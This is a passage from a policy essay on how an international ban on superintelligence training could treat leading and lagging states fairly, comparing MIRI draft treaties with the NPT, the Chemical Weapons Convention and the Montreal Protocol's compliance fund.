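India was right that the date is arbitrary, because nothing that happened before 1967 made the five more trustworthy than India, which tested in 1974. But an unfair treaty can still be better than none, and the results of India's refusal were dangerous. India tested again in May 1998, Pakistan followed within weeks, and two neighbours that have fought several wars now have nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended India's 1998 tests in an article that year called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their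 rule against supplying states that refuse full inspections, which gave India a benefit for which other states had given up the bomb.

### What the non-nuclear states got

Most governments have more to fear from a nuclear-armed neighbour than from a distant great power, so they could gain from the NPT even though it was unequal. The number of pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war also grows much faster than the number of nuclear states. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, and 25 would make 300.

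President Kennedy warned in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. There are nine today: the original five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

Scher and colleagues report that the NPT generally gets credit for keeping down the number of nuclear-armed states. It probably deserves much of that credit, but Kennedy's prediction that many more states would get the bomb was part of his case for a test ban, not a careful forecast. American alliances also protected Japan and West Germany, and American pressure helped to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the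 nuclear weapons on its territory, and has invaded twice since, which is a warning to other states considering disarmament.

The evidence on Article VI is less favourable. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. By January 2025 the total had fallen to 12,241, with 90 per cent in American and Russian hands, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is a fall of five-sixths from the peak, which a defender of the bargain can cite, but most of it followed from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last treaty limiting those two arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

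Non-nuclear states had already given up their best means of applying pressure. The NPT provided for a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states obtained new promises on disarmament and a stronger review process, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

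Frustrated by slow progress on nuclear disarmament, 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which makes the weapons illegal for every Party. A nuclear-armed state may join if it takes its weapons out of service at once and destroys them on an agreed schedule, which the Parties have limited to ten years. The rules are the same for all Parties, but none of the more than 70 states that have joined had nuclear weapons to give up.

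### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties meet about every five years to review how well the treaty is working. The 2026 conference in New York, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. The last agreed text dates from 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026).

Accounts of the failure differ. Jiji Press attributes it to disagreement over disarmament. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames a single regional issue, Iran, and sees the same pattern in 2015 and 2022. The most detailed account is Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), which draws on interviews with diplomats. The United States insisted that the document state that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation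 of American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the wording on Iran a very important reason for the impasse but said other sections had also caused difficulties.

Because the dispute over Iran was so prominent, the conference's failure is by itself weak evidence about Article VI. The draft is better evidence for India's view. Geo News reports that negotiators, to win agreement, had already removed a direct call on the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START. Even a successful conference would therefore have asked little of the two countries with the largest arsenals.

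Viet described a third failure as disastrous for the treaty, but Russia's foreign ministry did not regard the lack of a conference document as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). In *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 review conference*, Khotcholava (2026) still found the Parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

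### Equal destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every Party, without exception, to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection. The original schedule required possessors to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous stocks within three years of the convention's entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all within ten. The Parties could extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012.

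Eight states declared stocks of chemical weapons. Russia and the United States had more than nine-tenths of the total, and both missed even the extended deadline. In 2011 the Parties voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let them continue destroying their stocks under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023. That day the OPCW, which oversees the convention, announced that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide (OPCW 2023).

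The states that had declared chemical weapons finished destroying them eleven years after the last permitted date. Inspectors could measure what remained, and the delay never released these states from the same duty to disarm that bound every other member. This success covers only declared stocks. Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* mentions that some states may still have secret reserves. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013.

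India's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention makes its objection to the NPT more credible. It declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent and had destroyed it all by 2009. India was willing to give up an existing weapon under a treaty that required the same of the great powers. That does not prove it would have given up nuclear weapons, which it valued far more, on the same terms.

### Why the nuclear powers accepted one model and refused the other

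The chemical convention nearly had two classes of member as well. In 1989 the United States proposed keeping 2 per cent of its stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. It dropped this proposal in 1991 and also renounced the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

The United States could give up its chemical weapons because they were of little military use to it. Protective suits and masks blunt their effect on trained troops, and the American stocks were old, leaking and expensive to guard. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of them in 1985, before the convention existed. The nuclear powers could also rely on nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack, so the chemical convention's equal rules depend partly on the NPT's unequal ones. Egypt refuses to join the chemical convention while Israel remains outside the NPT, because Egypt would be giving up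 one kind of weapon while its neighbour kept a stronger one.

Nuclear weapons have no such substitute. The five regard them as a guarantee against invasion, and each fears disarming before the others.

A ban on superintelligence could follow the chemical weapons model if governments came to believe that the technology would kill whoever built it, because no government needs such a weapon. At present they tend to see it as a prize. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that hopes of a decisive national advantage drive the competition between the United States and China. It adds that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models. Existing AI systems are even harder to give up, because they are useful whatever governments believe about superintelligence.

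### What a ban on training leaves in place

The equal training limits in the MIRI drafts would leave nobody with a superintelligence, because nobody has one now. Scher and colleagues observe that the NPT limits an existing threat, whereas their draft is meant to prevent one from arising. A better comparison than the NPT would be a treaty signed in 1944 that banned nuclear weapons before the first test but let the United States keep its reactors, uranium and physicists.

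The starting date would still matter. Suppose A's best model took 10²⁶ operations to train. A could keep using it and train it further with up to 10²³ operations. C could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of what A's model took. The agency could test A's model, but under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* other Parties would gain access only if the model's owner agreed.

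Chips would also stay with their owners, provided that inspectors could monitor them. A has about nine times as much computing power per head as C. Under the report draft, the executive council may limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to the number needed for replacements and modest expansion. If new chips only replaced old ones in the same places, the nine-to-one ratio would last as long as the treaty.

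### The complaint and the replies to it

C's government could make its complaint in five steps:

1. The ban prevents C from building anything better than A's present models.
2. A keeps those models, most of the chips and the most experienced engineers.
3. These are valuable in trade and in war even if AI never improves again.
4. Without the ban, C would have narrowed the gap.
5. A treaty should not leave a state permanently behind unless safety requires it or the state receives compensation.

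C is largely right about what it may build, although the drafts allow exceptions for uses such as medicine. What A already has is less permanent than it looks. AI chips last only a few years, C can download some of the strongest older models for free, and engineers barred from frontier research will gradually lose their advantage. But A's best models are private, and they can write software and search for security flaws, so they would be valuable to A's companies and army for a long time.

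The claim that C would otherwise have caught up is the most doubtful. Scher and colleagues think AI systems might start doing AI research themselves and become vastly more capable within months or a few years. The state with 80 per cent of the chips would probably reach that point first, and C might never catch up. In that case the ban stops A's lead from growing. If progress is gradual, C's claim is much stronger, since followers can copy what leaders discover. The estimated six-month gap between American and Chinese companies suggests that followers can stay close.

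C can fairly object only to the terms of the treaty that safety does not require. These include giving new chips to the states that already have the most and letting A alone decide when the ban ends. C has no good claim to a higher training limit, because safety requires that limit.

A would reply that the leaders give up most. Scher and colleagues list as a drawback of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A's reply and C's complaint can both be true, because A would keep what it already has but stop moving further ahead.

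In the earlier example, C gave up growth worth about $400 per person after ten years. At the same rate, A would give up about $1 trillion a year, or $3,400 per person. A's sacrifice is five times as large in dollars but about the same share of income. Losing 5 per cent of one's income is usually harder for someone on $7,800 than for someone on $66,700.

A could also partly reverse its sacrifice. Suppose that the four states together have 10 million chips like the H100, divided in proportion to their computing power, and that training a dangerous system takes 10²⁸ operations. Both figures are invented. The table shows how long A and C would each need to train such a system if the treaty collapsed and each used all its chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

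| Limit on chips | A's chips | C's chips | Time for A | Time for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, shares stay as they are | 8 million | 1.5 million | 15 days | 78 days |
| Both limited to C's level | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 78 days | 78 days |
| C allowed to reach A's level | 8 million | 8 million | 15 days | 15 days |

With the present shares, A could finish nine weeks before C. C therefore has both a military and an economic reason to object to A's stock, and A could get its way inside the treaty by threatening to leave.

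### Equal limits on possession

The safest way to make A and C equal is to reduce A's stock, as the chemical convention reduced Russia's and America's. A would have to give up 6.5 million chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, they would be worth roughly $200 billion, or 1 per cent of A's yearly GDP. A would also lose the services those chips provide, and might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that without the existing chips and factories a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much more time to stop it. They chose to let the chips remain as a compromise between safety and political feasibility.

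Models are harder to eliminate than chips. An inspector can count munitions, but a trained model can fit on a few storage drives. Nobody could prove that A had deleted every copy, so an equal duty to destroy models would mostly disarm the states that obeyed it.

Equality at A's level would please both governments more but be more dangerous. If the world's stock grew by 5 per cent a year and all the growth went to C, C would have about 7.8 million chips after ten years, nearly as many as A. It could then train the system in the example in about 15 days instead of 78. Inspectors would have to detect a breach, and governments agree on a response, in a fifth of the time. Some growth for C may be worth the added danger if C would otherwise stay outside the treaty, but each increase should wait until inspectors can monitor the new sites.

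### Shared custody

A state could keep its chips but lose the ability to use them alone. Scher and colleagues describe three ways to arrange this, though their draft adopts none of them. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several states to keep running. Or Parties could move important clusters to third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty.

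For C, the benefit depends on whether it holds one of the keys. If A and another great power held them all, shared custody would only make the privileged class larger. If C had a key, A could no longer break out in 15 days, and C would not need millions more chips to feel secure.

The same devices create new dangers. A hacker who took control of the switches could shut down hospitals and banks that depend on AI, and C could threaten to withhold its approval to gain leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. If clusters are moved abroad, the host could seize them for its own use. Approvals that expire after several weeks would be safer than a switch that works at once, because the Parties would have time to settle a dispute before anything stopped. But A could use that time to cheat, so the approval period has to be shorter than a dangerous run.

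### An end date or a review

Both MIRI drafts have no end date and provide for a review every three years, but the reviews would give C little power. In the report draft, only the executive council can amend the agreement, and it may ignore other Parties' recommendations. The book draft lets any Party block an amendment, so A could veto a change that C wanted.

An end date would give C far more leverage, because A would have to offer something to keep the ban. It would also be the most dangerous remedy, since the ban might expire before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence safely. Requiring the Parties to renew the ban at each review would be hardly better. If each review had a 10 per cent chance of deadlock, the ban would have only a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of surviving eight reviews, or 24 years. The NPT's last three review conferences ended without agreement, and the treaty survived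 because it did not need their agreement to stay in force.

The treaty could instead put the end date on the leaders' privileges. The training limits would continue indefinitely, but A's right to more chips than C, or to a permanent council seat, would lapse after perhaps ten years unless a majority of the other Parties renewed it. If the Parties deadlocked over renewal, A's advantage would shrink and the ban would stay in force. A might still leave the treaty as the date approached. Both drafts would require it to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but the other Parties might not be able to enforce this.

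### Who decides when the ban can end

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban. Researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI systems under human control, and experts should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. These conditions are sensible, but someone has to judge whether they are met. In the report's draft, that would be the executive council, which starts with the two states best placed to resume the race.

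The treaty could require separate approval from the frontier states and from the latecomers, each with its own scientific panel. This would make a premature restart less likely. If each panel had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly declaring the technology safe, and their errors were independent, the chance of both making that mistake would be only 4 per cent. In practice the panels would read the same research and share some of its errors, so the chance would be between 4 and 20 per cent. The latecomers' panel would also need money for its own experts, or it would just repeat what the frontier states' experts had told it.

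Double approval should apply only to loosening the rules. If tightening them also required both groups' approval, either could block an emergency reduction in the training limits. The drawback of double approval is that C could withhold its consent even after the danger had passed, to get better terms from A, and people everywhere would wait longer for any benefits of a safe superintelligence.

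## Helping states that cannot comply and judging those that do not

A government may break a treaty because it lacks the means to comply or because it is unwilling to. The treaty body should help governments that can't comply and put pressure on those that won't. If it confuses the two, it will waste money on governments that are cheating or punish governments that were trying to comply. Breaking a core duty is equally dangerous in both cases, so the body has to stop the breach without waiting to learn the reason.

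### Telling inability from unwillingness

Governments that cheat seldom admit it, and an obvious excuse is that they were too poor to comply. A treaty body can test that claim with four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Points to inability | Points to unwillingness |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance plan | Dated steps, with a budget and a named office | General promises, or a new plan after each missed date |
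| Access for inspectors | Prompt, even to embarrassing sites | Delays, or visits only to chosen buildings |
| Use of aid offered | The state puts staff and equipment to work | The state takes cash but refuses inspectors |
| Profit from the breach | The state gains little or nothing | Fees, exports or military advantage |

A state's response to an offer of aid is especially informative, because the treaty body can design the offer. Any government would welcome cash, but inspectors and customs equipment appeal mainly to one that wants the breach to end. Suppose the AI agency thinks state D is equally likely to be unable or unwilling to comply, and that an unable state would accept inspectors nine times in ten and an unwilling one twice in ten. If D refuses, the chance that it is unwilling rises from 50 to 89 per cent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1)). If it accepts, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.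 A frightened government might refuse because it suspects the inspectors of spying, so the agency should offer teams from several countries before it draws a conclusion.

In many cases a state is partly unable and partly unwilling to comply. D's president may want the ban enforced while the head of customs takes bribes from chip smugglers. Inability also depends on what a government chooses to buy. The licensing office in the earlier example costs $100 million a year, roughly the price of one modern fighter aircraft. If D buys the aircraft and then says it cannot afford the office, its inability is partly a choice. A state that spends the same money on vaccines has a much better excuse.

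### How the ozone treaty pays for compliance

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the costs beyond what a country or factory would have spent anyway. A government first draws up a plan with one of four international agencies, such as the World Bank or the UN Development Programme. The Fund's secretariat then checks the costs, and an Executive Committee with equal numbers of developed and developing countries decides whether to approve the plan. For longer plans, the committee usually pays in instalments and can withhold the next one if the country misses its targets.

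A hypothetical refrigerator factory shows how the Fund calculates a grant. The factory uses 60 tonnes of CFCs a year, and converting it takes $1.2 million of new equipment. The Fund subtracts $200,000 for a modernisation the owner wanted anyway, then adds $100,000 for the substitute's higher running costs during the short period that the Fund covers. The extra cost is therefore $1.1 million. If a company from a developed country owns 30 per cent of the factory, the Fund pays only the other 70 per cent, or $770,000. This comes to $12.83 per kilogram of CFCs, just below the $13.76 ceiling that the Fund set for such factories in 1995.

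The Fund also refuses to pay for production capacity that a company installed after a cut-off date. Otherwise investors could build polluting factories to be paid for converting them. It helps pay for small government ozone offices, which license imports and collect data. For a state like D, these offices matter at least as much as the factories, because without them nobody would know whether the country was complying.

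The sums are modest. At one meeting in July 2026, the committee approved $111 million for work in 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). It also approved pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, whose weaknesses had let the illegal CFC-11 go unnoticed for years.

Every three years the Parties refill the Fund, after an expert panel has estimated the need. For 2027–2029 the panel estimated $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the negotiations. In November 2026 the Parties settled on $695 million, with $360 million in new money and $335 million carried over (allAfrica). That is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need, and 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026 (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and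 Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). The large carry-over may mean that countries could not use the earlier money as fast as donors supplied it, in which case the shortage is less severe than it looks. But most developing countries have only just begun to phase down HFCs, and the panel expects needs of at least $1.1 billion in 2030–2032.

An AI treaty could use the same method for D. Without the treaty, D would have no licensing office, so the whole $100 million a year is an extra cost. Paying it would add a tenth to the agency's $1 billion budget. The method would not compensate C for the growth it forgoes, because lost growth is not an expense of carrying out a duty.

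### When a state reports that it cannot comply

The ozone treaty makes developing countries' capacity to comply depend on the help they receive. Under Article 5, a developing country may notify the Secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet an obligation because money or technology has not arrived as promised. The Secretariat passes the notice to all Parties, who decide what to do at their next meeting. Until then, nobody may start the non-compliance procedure against that country.

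This protection encourages honesty and puts pressure on donors, but copying it unchanged for a core duty would be dangerous. If rich states underfunded an AI treaty as they have underfunded the ozone treaty, D could give notice, and it would be unclear for months whether the ban applied on its territory. The notice should protect D from penalties, but the chips should stay switched off.

The non-compliance procedure, which the Parties adopted in 1992, can start when another Party complains, the Secretariat notices a problem in a state's data, or the state reports itself. An Implementation Committee of ten Parties hears the state's explanation, negotiates a plan with yearly limits and recommends a decision to the meeting of all Parties. The Parties can assist the state, formally caution it, or suspend its rights under the treaty, including rights to trade in the controlled chemicals and to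 receive money. Typically, they treat the state as a member in good standing while it keeps to its plan, and warn that its suppliers may have to stop exporting to it if it does not.

The committee has worked by consensus, though the choice of its members is political. According to an Ozone Secretariat report on a July 2026 meeting, two rival candidates for an East European seat might force the first vote in the protocol's history.

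Russia, a nuclear power with a collapsing economy, was the procedure's hardest early case. In May 1995 it told the other Parties that it could not stop using CFCs by the January 1996 deadline and asked for more time. Its first plan was thin and its data were incomplete. Smugglers were also selling Russian CFCs in the West, so some people in Russia were profiting. By the four tests, Russia was partly unable and partly unwilling to comply.

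In December 1995 the Parties supported international aid for Russia but tied it to better reporting and to limits on CFC exports, over Russian protests. Because Russia did not count as a developing country, the money came from outside the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, provided about $60 million in stages, mainly to convert industries that used the chemicals. In 1998 ten donor countries pledged another $19 million to close the factories that made them. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

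The combination of money, export limits and patience worked. It is hard to tell which contributed most, because Russian industry was shrinking anyway. Patience was possible only because, as with the grace periods, the ozone layer could withstand a delay.

### Duties without enough help

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, are an example of a treaty that requires capacity but leaves the financing vague. The version that took effect in June 2007 requires every state to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to dangerous outbreaks. States had until June 2012 to build these core capacities, which include laboratories, trained staff and controls at ports. The regulations call for states to help one another with money "to the extent possible" but did not create a fund.

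By the deadline, only about a fifth of states said they had the required capacities. States could request a two-year extension and, in exceptional circumstances, another two years. By November 2014, 64 had declared themselves ready, 81 had asked for the second extension, and 48 had not told the World Health Organization (WHO) their intentions. Ebola was then spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which lacked much of what the regulations required. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

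The last extension ran out in 2016, when many states were still not ready. Since then governments have scored themselves every year. The average has recently been about 65 out of 100 worldwide and around 50 in WHO's African region. These scores may be too high, because a 2018 comparison by Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz found that governments tended to rate themselves higher than outside experts did. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a mechanism to coordinate funding, but it mostly directs states to money that others hold.

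Deadlines alone achieved little, and extending them did not get laboratories built. It is less clear from this case why governments missed them. Some were too poor to comply, while others had the money but preferred to spend it on hospitals, which voters could see. WHO could not tell the two groups apart, because in the early years it relied on governments' own reports.

Security Council Resolution 1540 relies even more on orders. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, after the discovery that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad. It obliges every UN member to have effective laws and border controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council used its binding powers, so states that had taken no part in the decision could not opt out. It recognised that some states would need help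 and invited others to offer it. A committee matches requests with offers but depends on donors for the money.

First reports were due within six months, but almost two decades later a handful of governments, most of them African, had still not sent one. Participation was still high for a duty that the Council imposed, and many states have passed new laws. But a law against trafficking in pathogens does little in a country where no customs officer can recognise them. Small island states also had reason to ask why this work should come before their own urgent problems. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

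Both cases involve duties like those an AI treaty would place on D, such as watching imports and keeping a register. They suggest D would probably pass the required law on time and then fail to apply it. The agency should therefore judge D by what its officers can do, for instance by sending a test shipment of chips through its main port.

### Albania's chemical weapons

Albania's communist government acquired about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in the 1970s and left it in bunkers in the hills near Tirana. Albania later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without declaring the stock. In 2003, after officials rediscovered it, the government told the convention's inspectors.

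Albania had neither the money nor the equipment to destroy its chemical weapons agent safely. In 2004 the United States agreed to pay through a programme it had created to secure Soviet weapons. Albania finished in July 2007, about ten weeks after the deadline but before any other declared possessor. The work cost roughly $48 million, or $3 million per tonne, which was about half a per cent of Albania's yearly output and a negligible sum for the United States.

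Albania did well on all four tests. It reported itself, admitted inspectors, used the aid and gained nothing from the old canisters. It was also an easy case, because nobody in Albania wanted the weapons. AI chips are useful and easy to sell, so an official who found some would be more tempted to keep quiet.

### Help or penalties

Cases like Albania's support one side of a long dispute about why states comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in a 1993 article and the book *The New Sovereignty* (1995), argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, limited capacity or the time that change takes. As a remedy they proposed managing compliance through clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and persuasion. They considered formal sanctions costly, rarely used and of doubtful legitimacy, since powerful states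 impose most of them.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?". They agreed that compliance is generally high but denied that this shows penalties are unnecessary. States may comply because most treaties require little more than what states would have done anyway. Downs and his co-authors call a treaty deep if it requires states to change their behavior substantially. A deep treaty produces larger gains from cooperation, but its penalties have to be larger because each member also has more to gain by cheating while the others comply.

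Some arithmetic illustrates their point. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected. Inspectors catch it with probability p, in which case it forfeits G and pays a penalty L. Cheating then loses money on average if pL is greater than (1 − p)G. In the earlier example, unrestricted AI was worth about $200 billion a year to C. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching C within the year, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion. If they have an 80 per cent chance, it has to exceed only $50 billion. A state that files its chip register late saves only a few clerks' salaries, so a published reprimand would be enough to deter it.

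The formula also explains why penalties are pointless for a state that cannot comply. D gains nothing from lacking customs officers, and a fine would leave it with less money to hire them. The two schools mostly describe different states. Chayes and Chayes are convincing about D and about most supporting duties, and Downs and his co-authors about A and C. Even the ozone treaty, often cited as an example of management, had trade restrictions in reserve.

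A ban on superintelligence is about as deep as a treaty can be, so it needs penalties. But neither school's remedy is enough for a core duty. Help takes years, and penalties don't deter a government that believes superintelligence would put it beyond punishment by giving it military supremacy. So the treaty also needs to provide for physically stopping a project, whatever the state's motives, and deciding on help or penalties afterwards.

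### Whether A could be treated like D

Both MIRI drafts set out a series of steps that can end in the use of force. A Party with a concern writes to the state in question, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the letter and five days to explain. If this does not settle the concern, the executive council can order an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, demand that the state hand over hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the drafts call Protective Actions. These range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. They must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. The state that carries them out must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, and it may not annex territory or change the regime.

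These rules are the same for A and D on paper, but in the report draft the council takes such decisions by consensus. If A sits on the council, as the United States and China would, it can block an inspection of its own sites and any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues defend the special position of those two countries by arguing that no agreement would work without them, and they expect each to watch the other with its own intelligence services. This monitoring may well restrain both, but it doesn't protect D. Any Party may take a Protective Action on "credible evidence", and the council reviews it only afterwards. A could bomb a warehouse in D by mistake and then veto the finding that it had acted wrongly.

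*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the MIRI book draft, is fairer. Eight of its fifteen council members can order an inspection, nobody has a veto, and the council must report on each Protective Action to all Parties. But both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections (surprise visits to suspected sites) a year in any one country. Twenty might cover every building in D that could hold a large cluster, but only a small fraction of such buildings in A. The limit should rise with the number of chips a state has.

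Fair voting would not give the weaker states the means to act. As precedents for enforcement, Scher and colleagues list sanctions on Iran and North Korea, the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, and air strikes on Iran and Iraq, none of which targeted a great power. They also mention the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. States often leave a treaty when a powerful member cheats, but that would be the worst possible response in an AI treaty.

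Trade shows the same imbalance. If A, B and C stopped trading with D, D would lose access to every other economy in the example. If B, C and D stopped trading with A, A would lose markets half the size of its own, and B, C and D would suffer too. In a real case at the World Trade Organization, Antigua and Barbuda won a ruling in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling, and arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Ordinary trade barriers would have hurt Antigua more than the United States, so the arbitrators let it suspend American copyrights and patents instead. The dispute remained unsettled long afterwards.

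Strong states can sometimes be penalized. In 2022 Western governments quickly froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. The freeze was costly, but the war in Ukraine continued. Military enforcement against a weak state can also be a serious mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had.

Nobody can make a strike on a nuclear-armed A as likely as a strike on D, so a fair system should depend on strikes as little as possible. Four changes would help.

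- A state under suspicion should not vote on its own case. With a council of two this would leave its main rival as sole judge, so the rule needs a larger council or an independent panel.
- Operators should have to switch off any cluster that inspectors cannot verify, without a council vote. Both drafts already include the duty, but in the report draft a council member can veto the technical body's decisions.
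- Large states should deposit a bond abroad when they join. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, deterring A from a gain of $1 trillion takes a penalty of $250 billion, or 1.25 per cent of its GDP. C's $50 billion is about the same share. D needs no bond while it hosts no large clusters.
- The agency should publish the evidence and the response in every case, leaving out technical secrets, so that D can see whether A received the same treatment.

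A might refuse these terms, especially the bond. The shutdown rule is the most valuable of the four and probably the easiest to obtain, because A would want it to apply to its rivals too. But A could still disobey an order to switch off its clusters. The shared controls described earlier, under which chips stop working unless several states approve, are the only remedy here that does not rely on A's cooperation at that moment.

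### D finds an undeclared cluster

Suppose the treaty has been in force for a year, and the temporary inspectors the agency promised D have not arrived. A technician tells the police in D's capital that a warehouse by the airport contains 200 undeclared H100 chips, worth about $6 million. Nobody in the government knows what they have been used for. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 200 chips reach the monitoring threshold in 14 hours and the prohibition threshold in about 58 days.

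D's police can take the most urgent steps without any experts. They cut the electricity within the hour, guard the building and leave the storage drives in place, because the drives may show what the chips computed. If D instead kept the cluster running while it spent ten days looking for a specialist, a prohibited run could complete another sixth of its computation.

The government then reports the find and invites the agency in. The report draft lets states ask for outside help in locating chips, but neither draft has anything like the ozone treaty's notice of inability. Under either draft, another Party could treat D's own report as credible evidence and attack the warehouse. A government that knew this might stay silent. The treaty should therefore bar penalties and Protective Actions against a state that reports its own breach, as long as the chips stay off and inspectors have full access.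 If an armed gang held the building and D could not regain control, that protection would end, though D could still ask for help in retaking it.

Agency staff arrive on the second day. They count the chips, copy the drives and compare serial numbers with the makers' sales records. A breach found in a poor country often began elsewhere. Suppose the evidence leads to a dealer in B and a company registered in A. Both governments must then answer for their own part, because the drafts forbid Parties to assist prohibited work abroad.

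Under the lighter terms proposed earlier, D has fifteen days to explain the breach. Within a month it submits a plan to train 40 customs officers at a cost of $4 million. D was already going to hire 10 of them, so the compliance fund pays for the other 30, or $3 million. Under the four tests, D counts as unable to comply because it has a plan, has opened the site, is using the help and earned nothing from the warehouse. The agency bears much of the blame because it did not send the inspectors.

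The agency could pay the chips' owner to hand them over, as Scher and colleagues suggest for some small clusters, but this might reward smuggling. A carbon-credit scheme under the Kyoto Protocol once paid chemical plants so much to destroy HFC-23, an unwanted by-product, that some appear to have made more of it. It would be safer to confiscate the chips and let D's universities use them in a monitored facility. This would give D a reason to look for more chips without giving smugglers a reason to bring them in.

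The judgement changes if the police find that the company has been paying a minister $5 million a year and D keeps the agency out. The cluster must still be shut down at once. After that, the Parties should stop chip exports to D, freeze the assets of the company and the minister, and seize the hardware if D restores the power. Broad sanctions would be a poor choice because a 5 per cent loss of GDP would cost each inhabitant of D $50 out of an income of $1,000, but would hardly affect the minister.

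If the same 200 chips turned up in A, they would be a tiny part of its 8 million, so an honest oversight would be easy to believe. A would have to switch them off just as quickly. But it has thousands of trained officials, so it could not claim that it was unable to comply, and it should lose part of its bond if a second hidden cluster is found.

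## Sharing benefits without spreading the danger

Aid for compliance pays for carrying out a duty, so it doesn't help a state that can comply but loses a great deal by doing so. C can afford its own licensing office, but it objects that the treaty may keep it from ever building an industry. Treaties often address such grievances by offering benefits in return for restraint, but when the treaty restricts a dangerous technology, the benefit states want is often the technology itself.

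### Three reasons to share

States can share benefits as compensation, which repays a state for what it gives up, or as inducement, which gives a state just enough to make joining worthwhile. They can also share benefits as a matter of justice, even with a state that would join for nothing. Negotiators rarely say which of these reasons they have in mind, although the three lead to very different amounts.

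Full compensation for C's forgone growth would cost about $200 billion a year after ten years. To accept the treaty, C might need $83 billion a year or nothing, depending on how much risk it believes the treaty removes. D gives up almost nothing at present, so compensation would bring it very little. Its claim rests on justice, because it is the poorest of the four, A put D's people at risk without asking them, and a cheap diagnostic service would help a country with few doctors far more than it would help A.

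The reason for sharing also affects what outsiders receive. If benefits are meant to induce states to join, they have to be for members only, since no government would join to get what it already has. But if justice requires rich states to share a medicine, a sick child outside the treaty has the same claim to it as one inside.

Compensation and inducement can also reward states for moving closer to the frontier before they sign, because they then have more to give up and can ask for more. Negotiators can limit this by measuring each state's loss against its position on a date before the talks began, much as the ozone fund does not pay for factories that opened after its cut-off date.

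### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower made the best-known offer of this kind to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. In a speech known as "Atoms for Peace", he proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 but never became the large store of fuel he had described. Instead, the United States and other suppliers dealt directly with dozens of countries, providing research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use.

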